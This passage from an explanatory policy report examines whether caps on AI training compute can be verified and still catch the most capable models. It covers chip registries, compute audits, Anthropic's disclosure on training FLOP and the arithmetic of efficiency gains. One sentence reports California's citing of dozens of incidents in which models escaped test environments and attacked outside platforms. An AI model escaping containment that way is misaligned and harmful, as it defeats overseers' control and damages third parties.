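Much of that reply fails if a government is running the forbidden project. A government would not fine itself, and it might not care about losing access to the European market. An employee who exposed a secret military programme could hardly expect whistleblower protection.

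Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced governments trying to deceive each other, with the United States and China as their main example. They also allow that if export controls on chips and strong security kept other countries well behind, the United States could control the most advanced AI development through domestic law alone, at least for a while.

A domestic regulator can demand company records and question employees under oath, while a treaty partner has only the access that the other side grants. Ansari concludes that tools already in use could support domestic reporting and licensing, but that a treaty would need the tools that are furthest from ready. Ansari thinks it may be enough, as with nuclear inspections, for tampering with those tools to leave evidence that an inspector can find, even if tampering remains possible.

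### The checks that caps rely on

Proposals for caps rely on a combination of checks. The table gives Ansari's ratings of some of the main ones. These ratings are one author's reading of the published research.

| Check | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | How much computing a customer had available | Available now |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are on site and whether declarations are true | Available now |
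| Chip registry | Where each advanced chip is, from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Operation counters on chips | How many FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run took place as described | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval by several governments | That no party starts a large run alone | Speculative |

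A registry is feasible because so few companies make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could therefore track new chips reliably, and could halt production if tracking failed. Chips already in circulation would be harder to track, because officials would have to find any that their owners did not declare when the agreement began.

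Inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Counters built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. Much of the difficulty then becomes political rather than technical, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive facilities.

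*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a step companies could take sooner: regularly reporting how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and having outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. Lifland argues, with what he calls medium confidence, that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs such audits, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on computers that nobody monitors.

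Under existing laws, developers report on individual models, so an omitted run leaves no gap in the figures. An audit of all a company's chips could reveal such a gap. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and auditors can account for 70 million of them. At 40% utilisation, the remaining two million chip-hours could supply about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditors could rule out a violation of a 10^25 cap that month, since even at top speed those hours would yield only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. They could not rule out a violation of a 10^24 cap, even though they had accounted for 97% of the chip-hours.

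## Whether a fixed compute line still catches the most capable models

A cap on training runs assumes that dangerous models come from runs above the line. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when bigger runs mostly meant better models, for the first filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. They still advised regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changed and to use other measures alongside them. A cap needs a tighter link between compute and capability than a filter does, and the link has to hold as long as the cap lasts.

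### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published the best evidence so far that training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that many took considerably less, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

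Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same statement on X. He then clarified that the figure covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The figure therefore includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

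Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), relays the article's further prediction that a developer that put no limit on the pace of its own research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. On this account, the size of a company's largest run matters less than it used to, even though its total computing power is as important as ever.

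In its disclosure, Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model and did not explain how it counted. The word "most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public evidence, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 models, but after the disclosure cut the estimate of the hardware behind them from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

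The missing counting method matters particularly for caps, because the EU's rules leave out a parent model's compute when another model learns from it by distillation. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, and if Anthropic counts as the EU does, a model under 10^26 FLOP may have depended on a run above that line, and a cap at 10^26 would have prevented both. The disclosure is good evidence that a company can release frontier models using less than 10^26 FLOP each, but weaker evidence that it could have built them if nobody had been allowed a larger run.

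### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above the 10^26 line, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. It also warned that efficiency gains might let developers build riskier models below the line. DeepSeek's latest models were already below it, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. California's SB 53 makes some allowance for this problem by requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

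Until the law changes, it does not apply at all to a developer that never does a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and if Kaplan is right, that developer could have one of the most capable models.

Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, according to 机器之心, and used that figure in a draft federal bill that circulated in Congress in October. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, Sacks added that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

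That comparison fits badly with Anthropic's disclosure four days later that some of its frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed line. The worry about small firms is better founded. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a startup with ordinary venture funding could afford.

Forecasts also support Sacks on the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator using a fixed threshold must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Epoch's own projections are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because developers document smaller models less often. Any public count also depends heavily on outside estimates of training compute, and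 Anthropic has said that those for Claude were too high.

A reporting law can avoid burdening many small developers by exempting them, as SB 53 does when it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. A cap can't exempt them, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company trains it. Regulators setting the line also face conflicting demands, since they would need to raise it to keep the number of regulated models manageable and lower it to keep covering models with a given capability as methods improve.

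California may be moving away from a fixed compute line. On 18 November 2026 the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending stronger AI laws. According to the governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Taken literally, standards for all companies would not depend on the 10^26 line.

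The announcement justifies the changes by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. There is little evidence that the FLOP line left those incidents out of scope. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it. The breach more likely fell short because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, which has nothing to do with the size of the training run.

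### The arithmetic of efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It is hard to measure over long periods because models soon score close to full marks on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method that places many tests and models on a single scale, so that even models with no tests in common can be compared. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

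If that rate continues, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

where C₀ is the compute needed today. A tenfold fall takes log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months, and a hundredfold fall takes about 31 months. A capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today would therefore cost 10^25 by early 2028 and 10^24 by the middle of 2029. The table shows the same calculation year by year, with a rate of threefold a year for comparison.

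| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year instead of sixfold, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today while staying under a 10^25 cap after about 25 months instead of 15. The slower rate delays the point at which a fixed threshold misses such a model but does not prevent it.

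The sixfold rate may overstate what a capped developer could achieve. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a mixture of experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks this matters little for whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development through better software alone. It could matter more under a cap, since gains measured on the largest runs may shrink for a developer confined to 10^24 FLOP.

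Progress could also be faster, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, as Anthropic describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and this may remove delays that came from waiting for people. The two effects push in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either under a cap. Fifteen months per factor of ten is a reasonable planning figure, but it could easily be wrong by a year.

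### Compute spent after training

The thresholds in the AI laws count only the compute used to make a model, not the compute used to run it, which has become an important source of capability. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and on hard problems more steps tend to produce better answers.

A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, takes about 10^15 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. If its owner allows a million tokens instead, the answer takes about 10^17 FLOP and may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same.

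Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time, and the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing can't show how much each contributed, which matters because a training threshold counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute reasoning models use to produce longer answers.

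Under a cap, a developer could train a model legally and make it more capable afterwards by buying more chips to run it on. Aguirre's proposal tries to close this gap by counting all the computation behind a system's output. Inspectors would then have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them, which is a much larger job.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to replace or supplement FLOP counts with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining loss would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, but Kaplan objects that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss.

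### A missed model under a filter and under a cap

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that matches the best in the world. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission because the model is above 10^25. In California, it has no duties under SB 53 if it has never made a larger run. The legislature can close this gap by lowering the threshold, since officials will hear about the model once it is on sale. The Commission could designate such a model as having systemic risk even if it had taken less than 10^25. The safety reports would come late, and the model might do damage in the meantime, but the regulator could still act.

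Under a cap at 10^26 the same run is legal. If the cap was meant to prevent models of that capability, it has failed by the time anyone can test the model. Officials could ban the model's use afterwards, but they could not recall the weights if they had been published or stolen. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore moderately bad for reporting laws and much worse for a cap at the same threshold. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute.

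How serious this problem is depends on where the ceiling is set. The proposals at 10^27 FLOP would have permitted all the models that Anthropic said were under 10^26, by at least a factor of ten. They might still stop the largest projects. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But if a developer can stay at the frontier below 10^26, as Kaplan expects, blocking that run would not stop the frontier from advancing.

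MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is more likely to catch the most capable models than a line at 10^26. Anthropic's figures give no reason to think that anyone can build a frontier model with that little compute today, and the calculation above suggests that it would take a few years before anyone could. The fourth premise is therefore true for a while if the fixed cap is low, but false if it is high.

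### Lowering the cap, limiting research and buying time

Advocates of caps can reply that a cap can be lowered over time. To hold capability constant while efficiency improves sixfold a year, an authority would have to halve the cap about every four and a half months. Ordinary lawmaking is too slow for that. If the EU took the full six months that its procedure allows for objections to a new threshold, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by almost 60% in the meantime. A yearly review like California's would leave the threshold up to six times too high. A treaty could avoid the delay by scheduling reductions in advance, but negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress.

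A falling cap also makes detection harder. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave outside monitored facilities need about two years at top speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 73 days to reach 10^23. If the cap fell tenfold, governments would have to register very small clusters or accept that someone could break the cap in under three months on unmonitored chips.

The other possibility is to slow the improvement in algorithms. If compute is the key resource for research, as Kaplan maintains, a government could limit research compute as well as the size of single runs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for such a limit. The limit would restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities and leave them free to use the rest for safety research, narrow products and serving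 customers. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their capabilities research as something else.

A company can evidently produce the necessary figures, since Anthropic has proposed how a company divides its compute as one of three public measures of the pace of AI development and has published a snapshot of its own. California's November report goes further in one respect by recommending that the state have power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. That would be a real ceiling, but officials could not enforce it by checking a FLOP count because it would limit an activity.

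Limits on research compute might also achieve less than their supporters hope. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The other half needed more, so a strict limit would probably slow progress noticeably, but researchers would keep finding improvements through small experiments that nobody could realistically police.

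Delay is probably the best case for a cap. A developer that would otherwise train at 10^27 FLOP but is capped at 10^25 must wait for a hundredfold improvement in efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the wait is about 31 months, or almost four years under a cap of 10^24. If the cap and the limits on research together slow the improvement to threefold a year, the waits grow to about four and six years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone complies and that developers gain nothing from running their models for longer. Even so, the waits are long enough to be useful to someone who wants time for safety research.

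Participants in the LessWrong thread disagreed about how much of that time the disclosure has taken away. One thought secret projects would now be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, a model of that strength would still take 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at top speed would need about 200 years to train it, or about 11 months if methods improve sixfold a year for three more years.
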